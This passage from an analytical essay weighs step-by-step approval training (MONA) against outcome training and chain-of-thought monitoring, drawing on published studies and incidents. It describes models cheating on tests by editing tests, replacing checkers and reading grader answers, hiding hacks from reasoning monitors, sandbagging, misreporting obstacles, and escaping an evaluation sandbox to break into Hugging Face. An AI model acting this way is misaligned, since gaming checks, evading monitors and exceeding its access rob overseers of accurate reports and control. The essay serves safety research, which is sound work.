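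Confirming that the proof was correct didn't require anyone to predict which lines would be useful. This doesn't show whether outcome training or approval training is better at producing such proofs, because a computer can check a finished proof from a model trained either way. But where a proof checker exists, a developer has little reason to reward only steps that an overseer finds promising. The checker can't replace the overseer, though, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that the step brings the proof closer to completion.

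### An agent that uses a computer

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked the MONA researchers how their method would work for a general-purpose agent that operates a computer (*All of Daniel Kokotajlo's Comments + Replies*). He imagined a training run with a trillion basic actions of about ten tokens each. One model would argue that an action was good, another would argue against it, and a third would judge. Together, they would use 10,000 tokens of reasoning per action. The judge would decide the reward without seeing what the action led to.

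Kokotajlo worried that the agent would learn to please the judges with actions that look good but don't accomplish anything. The debates would also use 10,000 trillion tokens, a thousand times as many as the agent's own actions would use.

Rohin Shah replied, in the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, that he saw no reason to expect such a weak agent to hack its judge. He gave the example of booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". At the next step, the overseer can see the history and should approve of going back and then clicking "Book". Shah expected an agent trained this way to be somewhat inefficient, sometimes clicking the wrong links, but still able to do useful work.

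He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this seemed safe and should prevent many simple mistakes. MONA's rule against using outcomes is meant to keep later consequences out of the approval, but the page that opens is part of the same step. A page could still mislead the overseer, though that would be single-step reward hacking, which MONA isn't designed to prevent.

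Shah would also make the steps larger, with perhaps 100 clicks or keystrokes in each. Even with 10,000-token debates, the judging would then take 100 trillion tokens, which is ten times as many as the agent's actions take, rather than a thousand times. But he thought an agent this weak would not need debate, because an ordinary human overseer or a language model could judge it. If each judgement took 100 tokens (an invented figure), the judges would write a tenth as much as the agent, though they would also have to read what it did. Shah took no position on how such an agent would compare with one trained on outcomes, though that comparison is what a developer would most want to know.

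Kokotajlo then asked why companies weren't already doing this if it worked. Shah, who works at one, declined to speculate much in public, but said he could suggest ways for any AI company to reach its goals more effectively, even if its only goal was more capable AI. So the absence of a product is only weak evidence that the method fails, though Shah's answer isn't evidence that it works.

Another commenter wondered whether the agent was needed, since the overseer could choose the actions itself and undo any that turned out badly. Training an agent on the overseer's approval might only teach it to copy what the overseer would have done, or to take impressive but useless actions. The best result would be an agent that finds useful actions the overseer wouldn't have thought of. Shah pointed out that MONA improved real performance in both language-model experiments. In the loan task, the monitor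 and the agent began as the same model, which suggests training added something. But the agent also learned from whether its decisions were correct, so the improvement didn't come from the overseer alone.

### Debating each step

Another commenter on the same blog post described a more detailed scheme for reasoning models, with debate at each step. A person sees a problem, its intended solution, the chain of thought so far and two possible next steps. AI debaters argue about which step is better until the person is convinced. One debater might point out that an insightful-sounding step only rephrases something from 50,000 tokens earlier, or that an incorrect step still brings the model closer to the answer. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and the debaters learn to convince the judge. The judge's verdicts then train the approval model that scores the agent, and people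 stay involved as the models improve.

The person would be told to value clarity as well as progress, so they would rate a leap they can't follow, even a correct one, below several clear steps to the same conclusion. The scheme therefore gives up some good moves to get reasoning that people can understand.

Its author thought people with AI debaters could give useful feedback on agents below superhuman level and on chains of thought shorter than a million tokens. With a more intelligent agent or a longer chain, a person might become so confused that their feedback had nothing to do with the real task. But the commenter argued that it would be easier to fool someone about the result of a several-week project than about a single step. That is a good argument for step-by-step approval over a person's opinion of the final result, but it doesn't apply when the alternative is a proof checker. The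 proposal also relies on an intended solution, which nobody has for many of the tasks that lack a final check.

### Late, costly and uncheckable results

Approval has the best chance of competing on tasks where outcome feedback is slow or expensive. If the result of a project takes three months to arrive, a developer who waits for it can complete only about four rounds of training a year. An overseer can judge a proposed next step the same afternoon. If each result requires a $10,000 laboratory experiment, 12 expert judgements at $100 each look cheap. (Both prices are invented.)

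Lindner gave Filan the example of a research assistant. He said he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and that students often bring him excellent ideas he wouldn't have had. An agent trained on his feedback might therefore become a much better researcher than he is, and better researchers could give it better feedback. His argument requires that the proposals he likes tend to succeed. An agent could also learn to write proposals that appeal to him but lead nowhere. This is Kokotajlo's worry, except that here the overseer can't correct the mistake one click later.

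A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues sorted tasks by how hard it is to evaluate an idea compared with having it. When good ideas are obvious once someone proposes them, MONA might do as well as the best outcome-trained models. When evaluation is difficult but still easier than having the idea, the agent may learn to flatter the evaluator. When evaluating an idea is harder than having it, the agent's suggestions don't help.

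The commenter proposed improving results on the difficult tasks by letting the evaluator learn from outcomes too. A trusted, weaker model would make the decisions, and a stronger one would earn reward only when the weaker model approved its advice. The replies objected that if the weaker model learns from results, it will learn to accept any advice that leads to high reward and stop limiting what the stronger model can do. If it doesn't learn from results, the arrangement is essentially MONA. Training it a little might give something in between, but nobody in the discussion could guarantee how that system would behave.

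Long projects also involve delegation, which is difficult to oversee one step at a time. Filan described an agent that writes a program, sets up a company or instructs another person to pursue a goal. The overseer can see that the goal is good and that the new program or company will probably achieve it, but can't foresee that it will do so in a harmful way. Lindner agreed that approving the step because it will probably achieve a good goal would bring the outcome reward back into the approval. Forbidding the agent to create anything that pursues a goal would be impractical because, as Filan observed, even talking to friends can count as doing so.

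A developer would also need a way to tell whether approval training was working. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained with MONA will often look worse than one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on the same feedback, because only the ordinary agent maximises the total reward that developers measure. A good evaluation kept out of training could show which agent is better. A developer who can't afford 80,000 laboratory experiments for training might afford 100 to compare two finished agents. If no result can ever be checked, the comparison also depends on human judgement.

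The judges also have to be good enough, and two results from 2026 are not very encouraging. The best judge that Fan and colleagues trained missed the first error in about half of the agents' runs, even though it could read each run to the end. An overseer under MONA has to judge an action before seeing most of what follows. However, choosing the better of two proposed actions may be easier than locating an error. The study also didn't use its judges to train agents, so it doesn't test a short horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* tests a short horizon with a learned overseer, but only in a simple gridworld, where the agent usually failed at the task.

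## Which learned exploits a short horizon would prevent

Judging every step is worthwhile only if outcome training teaches models exploits that a short horizon would prevent. Models trained on outcomes do cheat, on more than half of the tasks in some tests. But most published examples are weak evidence for shortening the horizon, because the model writes a single piece of code that a competent reader would reject immediately. Better evidence comes from bad actions that benefit the model only later, and from sequences in which no single action looks bad.

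### How often the models cheat

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could probably still detect reward hacking and patch it before it did catastrophic harm. Five months later, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those problems, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that cheating was more common on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program there, though the problems were also harder.

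In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the processor to finish, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. On a programming-contest problem, o3 replaced the function that checks solutions with one that always reports success.

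When METR asked o3 whether a plan to cheat matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Telling it not to cheat had almost no effect on the one task where METR tried this. o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences.

METR probably missed some cases. When it compared its two detection methods on runs of an older Claude model, they found five cases in total, only two of which were found by both methods.

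Because it can be hard to say what counts as cheating, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to return 3 when the correct answer is 2. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated.

On tasks that involved repairing real software, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. On short, single-file problems with one wrong value, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. The researchers made honest success impossible, so these figures don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work.

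Prompt wording mattered far more here than it had for METR. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under a strict one, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The difference may be that the strict prompt gave the model an alternative to cheating, which was to stop and point out the faulty tests. On the software-repair tasks with contradictory tests, the researchers also let models end the run by asking a person to step in. This cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

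### Where the cheating comes from

Neither group could see how developers had trained these models or tell which rewards had led them to cheat. METR thinks the models learned to cheat for reward in training and kept cheating in its tests, where they earned no reward.

Experiments with smaller models support this. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports training several open models with verifiable rewards while tracking how often they really solved the task. Some never learned to cheat. The others began cheating when their real performance levelled off or started to fall. The cheating carried over to harder programming problems, though at lower rates.

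*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that the cause is a reward that depends only on matching the final answer. Under such a reward, a model that can't derive the answer does better to guess one and check it than to give up, because a correct guess gets the same reward as a proper derivation. The paper recommends penalising the process as well as the outcome.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that finer credit assignment did not eliminate reward hacking in models with up to 14 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning on simple grid-based safety tests. This is expected if the reward itself is faulty, because training then identifies more accurately the actions that exploit the fault. The experiments did not test a short horizon.

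Learning to cheat on code can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. For *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments known to be exploitable. One exploit was to exit the program with a success code before the tests could fail. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in unrelated situations. When Anthropic asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

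Anthropic then repeated the training with prompts that described cheating as acceptable. The model still almost always cheated, but its misbehaviour in other situations fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think this happened because the model no longer associated cheating with being the kind of system that does harmful things.

This result weakens the assumption behind MONA that a single-action exploit usually does less harm. Quitting early takes one action and does little damage by itself, but learning to do it made the model more dangerous in general. Reward hacking is therefore a more urgent problem, but the result doesn't strengthen the case for a short horizon, because MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits.

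### The models of 2026

Cheating rates now vary widely between developers. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios that give an agent the chance to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists xAI's Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%.

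The low rates suggest that developers can greatly reduce the kinds of cheating these scenarios cover. Gray Swan tested finished models, so its figures can't show which training methods reduced the cheating. Even an agent that cheated at a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, if each were independent.

Other findings make the low scores harder to interpret. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports that, in tests on 21 text games with planted loopholes, a model's cheating rate in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it is being tested. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, a fault that a coding test with a pass mark could easily miss.

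The most serious recent case happened in OpenAI's own tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity evaluation that July got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), the models were looking for answers that would raise their benchmark scores. A second Fortune article reports that one of the two models involved had cheated so often in an earlier assessment that the evaluator could not be confident about its real abilities.

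### Sorting the exploits by steps

Neither METR nor Zhong and colleagues sorted their examples into single-step and multi-step exploits, so the table below is an interpretation of the published descriptions. It assumes that the overseer reads everything the model does in a step. The last two rows come from the MONA experiments.

| Exploit | Would the overseer reject an action on sight? | Must two actions work together? | Does the answer depend on step size? |
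|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising particular tests and returning the answers they expect | Yes, if the overseer compares the code with the instructions | No | Hardly |
| Redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds | Yes | No | Only if the model spreads the trick over several edits |
| Counting calls to a function so that it can give different answers to the same question | Probably, though a counter can look innocent | No | Yes, since separate edits could hide its purpose |
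| Replacing the function that checks solutions | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Returning the grader's own answer and disabling its timer | Yes | Not if the model writes both in one file | Yes |
| Quitting early with a code that signals success | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Editing the tests and then submitting | Yes, because the instructions forbid the edit | Only in the sense that the edit earns nothing until the model submits | Yes |
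| Guessing an answer and checking it | Perhaps not, since this can be a sensible method | Yes, if each line of reasoning is a step | Yes, since the whole response can also count as one step |
| Breaking into outside systems for benchmark answers | Yes, several of them | Yes | Only if the whole run counts as one step |
| Writing easy tests and then a trivial program | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding an applicant's nationality in a loan summary | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

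Most of the coding exploits fit inside a single action, including the function that counts its calls. The counting happens in sequence as the program runs, but the model writes the whole exploit at once, and the overseer can read it before the program runs. A one-step horizon would not discourage this exploit if the tests ran as part of the same step.

Editing the tests is the hardest exploit to classify, and it is also very common. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 sort the successful cheating on repair tasks with contradictory tests. By its count, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder had edited the tests in more than 79% of cases, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods. By a strict reading of Farquhar and colleagues' definition, an edit followed by a separate submission is a multi-step exploit, because neither step earns reward alone. But all the wrongdoing is in the edit, and an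 overseer who notices it doesn't need to understand what comes later.

An agent that takes more actions in a run will tend to cheat more often in it, even if every exploit takes only one action, because it has more chances. This makes benchmarks such as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) harder to interpret. That benchmark gives 13 leading models tasks that need several tool calls, both separately and in chains, and uses chain length as a proxy for the horizon. If cheating increases with chain length, someone still has to read the runs to find out whether the exploits needed more than one action.

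### Why a late reward matters

Ordinary reinforcement learning could stop forbidden edits if the overseer always noticed them and penalised them heavily enough, but real overseers miss some. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in completed attempts. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the software-repair tasks, where the code was more complex. METR found that even people sometimes need to know the task well and read the code carefully to recognise a cheat.

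Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of passing honestly and is certain to pass if it edits the tests. Passing is worth 1, so the edit gains it 0.6 on average. The overseer scores the edit before the agent submits, and deducts 1 if they notice what it does. These numbers are invented:

| How often the overseer notices | Advantage of editing, with later rewards counted | Advantage of editing, with a one-step horizon |
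|---|---|---|
| Never | +0.60 | 0 |
| 42% of the time | +0.18 | −0.42 |
| 65% of the time | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| Always | −0.40 | −1.00 |

If later rewards count, the overseer has to notice more than 60% of the edits to make cheating earn less reward than honest work. With a one-step horizon, noticing any of them is enough, because the edit no longer gets credit for the pass that follows. Even if the overseer never notices, the agent has no reason to prefer cheating, provided that the edit doesn't look better than honest work. The horizon therefore matters even for some exploits that are visibly wrong, because it lets a developer use a less watchful overseer.

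The advantage disappears if the agent edits and submits in one action, because the pass then counts towards that action under either method and both columns show the same figures. To get this protection, a developer has to score the edit before the tests run and keep the test results out of the score.

A larger deduction would also work in this example, if the developer knew how large to make it. With a deduction of 2, editing would lower the agent's expected reward under ordinary training once the overseer noticed 30% of the edits. But a heavy penalty for visible cheating also rewards the agent for making its cheating harder to notice, and the agent can spend many steps doing that.

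Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent learns to make money by sending malicious emails. A scanner checks outgoing code, so under ordinary reinforcement learning the agent might learn to compress the code first, which stops the scanner from detecting it. The compression earns reward only later, when the emails get through, and MONA would give the agent no credit for that later reward. An overseer might not suspect anything, but would also have no particular reason to approve of compressing a file.

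In this example, an attentive overseer may not be enough, because the preparation looks harmless. The same is true of the easy tests and the loan summaries in MONA's experiments. None of the examples published by METR or by Zhong and colleagues is as clear a case. That may be partly because of how people find examples. METR looked for implausibly high scores and for runs that another model flagged as suspicious, and both methods would probably miss a sequence of ordinary-looking actions with a plausible result.

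### Would it have prevented the break-in?

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to a multi-step exploit outside an experiment designed to produce one. The models earned nothing by getting onto the internet unless they then found answers, which they couldn't have reached any other way. Several of the actions also looked bad in themselves. An overseer who understood that a model was entering another company's systems without permission could reject that action without foreseeing its effect on the model's benchmark score.

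Yet staff let the evaluation continue after a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They had traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board. The staff were responding to a security alert, not scoring actions for training, so their decision doesn't show how a MONA overseer would have scored the same behaviour. It does show that people can see a warning sign and still misjudge it, especially in a test where they expect a model to attack computer systems.

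It is also uncertain what short-horizon training would have changed. The break-in happened during an evaluation, so the models weren't being trained on it at the time. They may have learned in training to look for answers wherever they could find them, perhaps through single-action exploits, and then used their general planning ability to take the habit much further. MONA doesn't stop a model from pursuing exploits that its training never directly encouraged.

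If long training runs had instead rewarded the models for getting past obstacles whenever this raised the final score, a short horizon might have weakened that tendency. Deciding between these explanations would require records of which behaviour the training reinforced. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model.

OpenAI has since reported improvement in related behaviour. According to its GPT-6 Astra safety report, the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as circumventing controls or gaining excessive access in realistic browsing and office settings. The research model behind the incident was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

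### Repairing the check

Developers have more direct remedies for single-action exploits than changing the horizon. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but it did not stop models from recognising particular tests or redefining what counts as equal.

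METR recommends a similar approach in training, where a developer can use a monitor to find an exploit and then repair the scoring program. Penalising the model instead would reward it for avoiding the monitor. Wang, Li and colleagues want benchmark designers to find such weaknesses in advance. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026), they identified eight recurring kinds of flaw from past incidents and built BenchJack, which uses coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to cheat.

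These repairs keep the advantages of outcome training, since the developer still needs only one check per run and the model can still find solutions that nobody foresaw. They work as long as someone, or some program, can find the weakness before or soon after the model does, and they would have stopped most of the exploits in the table. They help much less when nobody recognises the weakness or when the task's outcome can't be checked reliably.

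### The argument about exploits that nobody notices

In 2025, AI safety researchers argued over those unrecognised exploits in the comments on a call for research proposals from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One of MONA's co-authors had listed it among the areas that deserved more attention, and said developers could use it in commercial training almost immediately. The team had found MONA about as hard to run as ordinary reinforcement learning, though deciding what the overseer should approve of would be harder in a real product. The co-author saw no point in accepting the loss of performance while simpler methods still worked well enough, and said nobody knew how large that loss would be.

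A sceptic replied that research on MONA was unlikely to change what developers did. If long-horizon training caused visible problems, developers would shorten the horizon without needing experiments on toy tasks to persuade them. But they would want strong evidence before giving up performance to prevent problems that nobody could see.

The sceptic also doubted that hidden long-horizon exploits would matter for the most important systems, the typical AIs that companies would use to make safety research twenty times faster. The sceptic would first accept a loss of performance for other measures, such as using weaker models where possible, or control, which aims to keep an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. The sceptic would change this advice if MONA reduced performance very little, or if there were decent evidence of hidden exploits with catastrophic consequences that MONA would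 prevent.

The co-author answered that developers can measure the benefit of removing a problem they haven't noticed. Suppose a coding model learns to leave out error-checking because this makes programs run faster. Its developers would penalise this if they knew, but they don't notice. When the programs later fail, people blame the difficulty of anticipating everything. A second model, trained with MONA, doesn't learn the habit. When the developers compare the two, they prefer the second because its code causes far fewer bugs, even though they never identified the fault in the first.

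This example is more like the edited tests than a long conspiracy. It involves one kind of bad action, leaving out the checks, which is rewarded later when someone measures the program's speed. MONA would help by excluding that measurement from the reward for leaving them out. It would still need an overseer who doesn't prefer the shorter code for another reason, such as readability.

The sceptic found this plausible, and thought it would become much more so once failures of this kind appeared in real products. But companies might keep patching individual failures without realising that the failures had a common cause, so the sceptic suggested that companies publish enough about their training for outsiders to spot the connection. The co-author thought this would take a drastic increase in openness, which would conflict with security and with commercial interests.

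The co-author's more important reason for starting early was that MONA takes practice. The biggest unsolved problem was how to give far-sighted approval that produces a capable model, and the co-author didn't think anyone had tried to solve it in realistic settings. A developer who waited until trouble appeared to try MONA would get poor results, and might wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work. Another researcher in the discussion thought MONA would obviously prevent multi-step exploits, but doubted that it would perform well enough to be the best use of a safety budget.

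Evidence published since then supports the sceptic's view of what models have visibly learned. It includes a great deal of reward hacking, but a careful reader or a better check could stop most of it. It provides little information about hidden exploits, because the exploits people noticed can't show how many they missed. The co-author's argument for practice depends on whether hidden exploits will become a problem before developers can learn to give good approval, not on whether there are many today.

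No published study appears to have trained a frontier reasoning model with MONA, and the method's original language-model tasks had only two steps. A more informative experiment would train two copies of a current coding agent on the same step scores, one with a one-step horizon and the other with the full horizon, in an environment where the agents could interfere with their own tests. The researchers would need to count both the cheating they could recognise at the time and the bugs that turned up later in each agent's code.

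## Reading the chain of thought instead of rewarding it

Reasoning models often write down what they are about to do, even when they are about to cheat. A developer could therefore reward only the final result and have a second model read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct. If this works, step-by-step approval is partly redundant, because the developer keeps the advantages of outcome training and still finds out about the cheating.

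*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for this approach. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, and included Shah and Lindner, who had helped to design MONA. They point out that a chatbot learns to make its replies look harmless because people rate them. Outcome training changes the reasoning only to make rewarded answers more likely, so the reasoning can reveal an intention that the model has learned to keep out of its replies.

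### Why a model would write down its plans

Part of the explanation is how these models compute. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models, passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write it out as a token and read it back. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

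This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, since a model could in principle use words with private meanings. In practice, models learn language from human writing and tend to keep using it in the ordinary way. They also write out their reasoning on tasks they could do without it, but Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable because training can change it.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, recall mostly hearing two years earlier that the chain of thought was too unfaithful to be useful. They disagreed, arguing that the reasoning tends to be misleading on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need it, and informative on hard ones. Their team at Google DeepMind tested the idea and found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task forces them to reason in writing.

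### When the monitor's score becomes a reward

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known experiments on this kind of monitoring. As Korbak and colleagues summarise them, a monitor that read the reasoning could catch misconduct more effectively than one that saw only the actions, even when the monitor was a less capable model. When Baker's team made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model could learn to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning and keep misbehaving.

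An example with invented numbers shows why. A model has to write a program, and an honest attempt scores 0.7 on the tests on average. A program that lists the expected answers scores 1.0, but the monitor deducts 0.5 if the model's reasoning mentions this trick.

| What the model does | Reward from tests alone | Monitor's deduction alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest program | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
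| Cheats and says so in its reasoning | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Rewarding the model for passing the tests, with no deduction, encourages cheating but not hiding it, so the monitor can find the trick and the developer can repair the tests. The deduction alone doesn't encourage cheating. Together, they make silent cheating the highest-reward choice. If the model couldn't cheat without working out the trick in writing, honesty would earn 0.7 and cheating 0.5. The effect of the deduction therefore depends on how much the cheating requires written reasoning.

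*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a real case that Google found while preparing its Gemini 4 Argon model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning in a small training run, which was not part of any production model. The figures come from the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

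| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start became about 126 by the end. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The penalty made the model's language much less revealing, so anyone counting only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. But nearly two thirds of the hacks were still mentioned in the reasoning.

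In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty was therefore probably the cause, although two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's review (also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*), adds that the company avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

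### Pressure that nobody intended

Keeping the reasoning out of the reward is difficult even for developers who have decided to do so. OpenAI had a policy against grading the chain of thought, but in 2026 an automated search of its past training runs found that it had accidentally graded it while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The models that graded these runs could read the reasoning.

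OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability and gave an early draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. All but one of these affected more samples than the accidents had, without substantially changing the properties OpenAI measured.

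This is compatible with the Argon result, because Google penalized the same shortcuts that appeared in the reasoning, whereas OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but may have largely ignored it.

Redwood Research estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern was about rare disclosures. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's runs. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of those runs, and the grader marked down only those mentions, it would penalise about 15 runs in a million. In a very large training programme, that might be enough to teach the model never to mention the goal, without changing its overall monitorability score. Redwood put the chance that the accident had suppressed such disclosures at perhaps 3%. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably still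 reveal an attempt to do something harmful, and developers would mainly have lost earlier evidence of its goals.

Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind. The post argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

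Even without these accidents, training would still put indirect pressure on the chain of thought. The same weights usually produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good can also make the reasoning look good. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on any reticence the older models learned. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these effects matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

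Repairing the tests can have a similar effect, even though it is the recommended response to a monitor's warning. The developer closes the loopholes that models mention and misses those they exploit without mentioning. When the next model is trained, the hacks that still earn reward are mainly the unmentioned ones. Korbak and colleagues describe this as possible evolutionary pressure across training runs. The pressure is much weaker than a direct penalty, but it can slowly make even a carefully used monitor less useful.

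### Measuring what a reader can tell

Developers need a way to notice if the reasoning becomes less informative. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI measures this. It defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating, from its reasoning. The reasoning doesn't have to be complete. A model multiplying large numbers may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

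Their measure is called g-mean². In its simplest form, it is

share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that flags 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no honest runs.

Some tests change the model's situation and check whether the monitor can detect the effect. For example, a hint might raise the share of answers that match it from 10% to 60%, an effect of 50 percentage points. The monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the model. Guan and colleagues sample each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. If the model gives a certain answer half the time with or without the change, chance will typically produce a difference of about 13 points between the two sets. The monitor then has no influence to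 find, so its failure to find one is not evidence about the reasoning.

During one large OpenAI training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly. The researchers found that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging on the test problems, and many of its remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The test had counted these as deliberate mistakes that the monitor missed, which made monitorability look worse than it was.

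OpenAI now uses 60% of the samples to decide whether a problem shows a real effect and the rest to calculate the score, so that a lucky result can't influence both. Under this rule, too few problems qualify after about step 600 to report a score. The correction removes the evidence that monitorability declined on this test, but it doesn't show that monitorability didn't decline, because there was hardly any sandbagging left to monitor.

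OpenAI has promised to report these evaluations for future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitoring remains an important part of its safety strategy, and has added results for models going back to o1. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that is easier to run, in which a language model rates how easy the reasoning is to follow and how much of the necessary working it contains. This could reveal a drift into unreadable text, but it would be less useful for detecting a model that sets out its working clearly and completely but leaves out its motive.

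A monitor also has to work on models that might try to evade it. OpenAI has measured how well models can control their own reasoning when asked to. Larger models had more control, but all models had less when they reasoned for longer or had more training after the initial stage. OpenAI concluded that such control was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time. Results vary between developers, however. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this control, which nobody knew at its release because the test didn't exist yet. Mowshowitz reads Google's report as showing that Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but that the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. One would expect this drop if hard tasks require written reasoning.

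Another possibility is to train models to be more open about their reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests this on three models with 4 to 24 billion weights. One version uses reinforcement learning, with a larger model as the judge. Three different models act as monitors in the evaluation, to guard against the trained model having only learned to satisfy its judge. The approach drops the rule against training on the reasoning, on the theory that pressure to disclose can help even though pressure to look innocent does harm.

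### The conflict with process supervision

Process supervision scores the steps of a chain of thought, and a monitor relies on the same text. If the scorer marks down a step that mentions cheating, the model can improve its score by omitting the mention. The two safety proposals therefore conflict, though both depend on understandable reasoning. The earlier hope was that models would learn to reason in ways people endorse, but monitoring depends on them revealing reasoning that people would not endorse.

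Some rewards on the chain of thought are riskier than others. DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language probably made it easier to monitor. Its safety reward also covered the reasoning, which gave the model an incentive to make that reasoning look safe. Korbak and colleagues list rewards for shorter reasoning, valid steps and inoffensive content among those that could make the chain of thought less faithful. A reward for valid algebra seems the least worrying, since an algebra mistake is rarely evidence of a bad motive.

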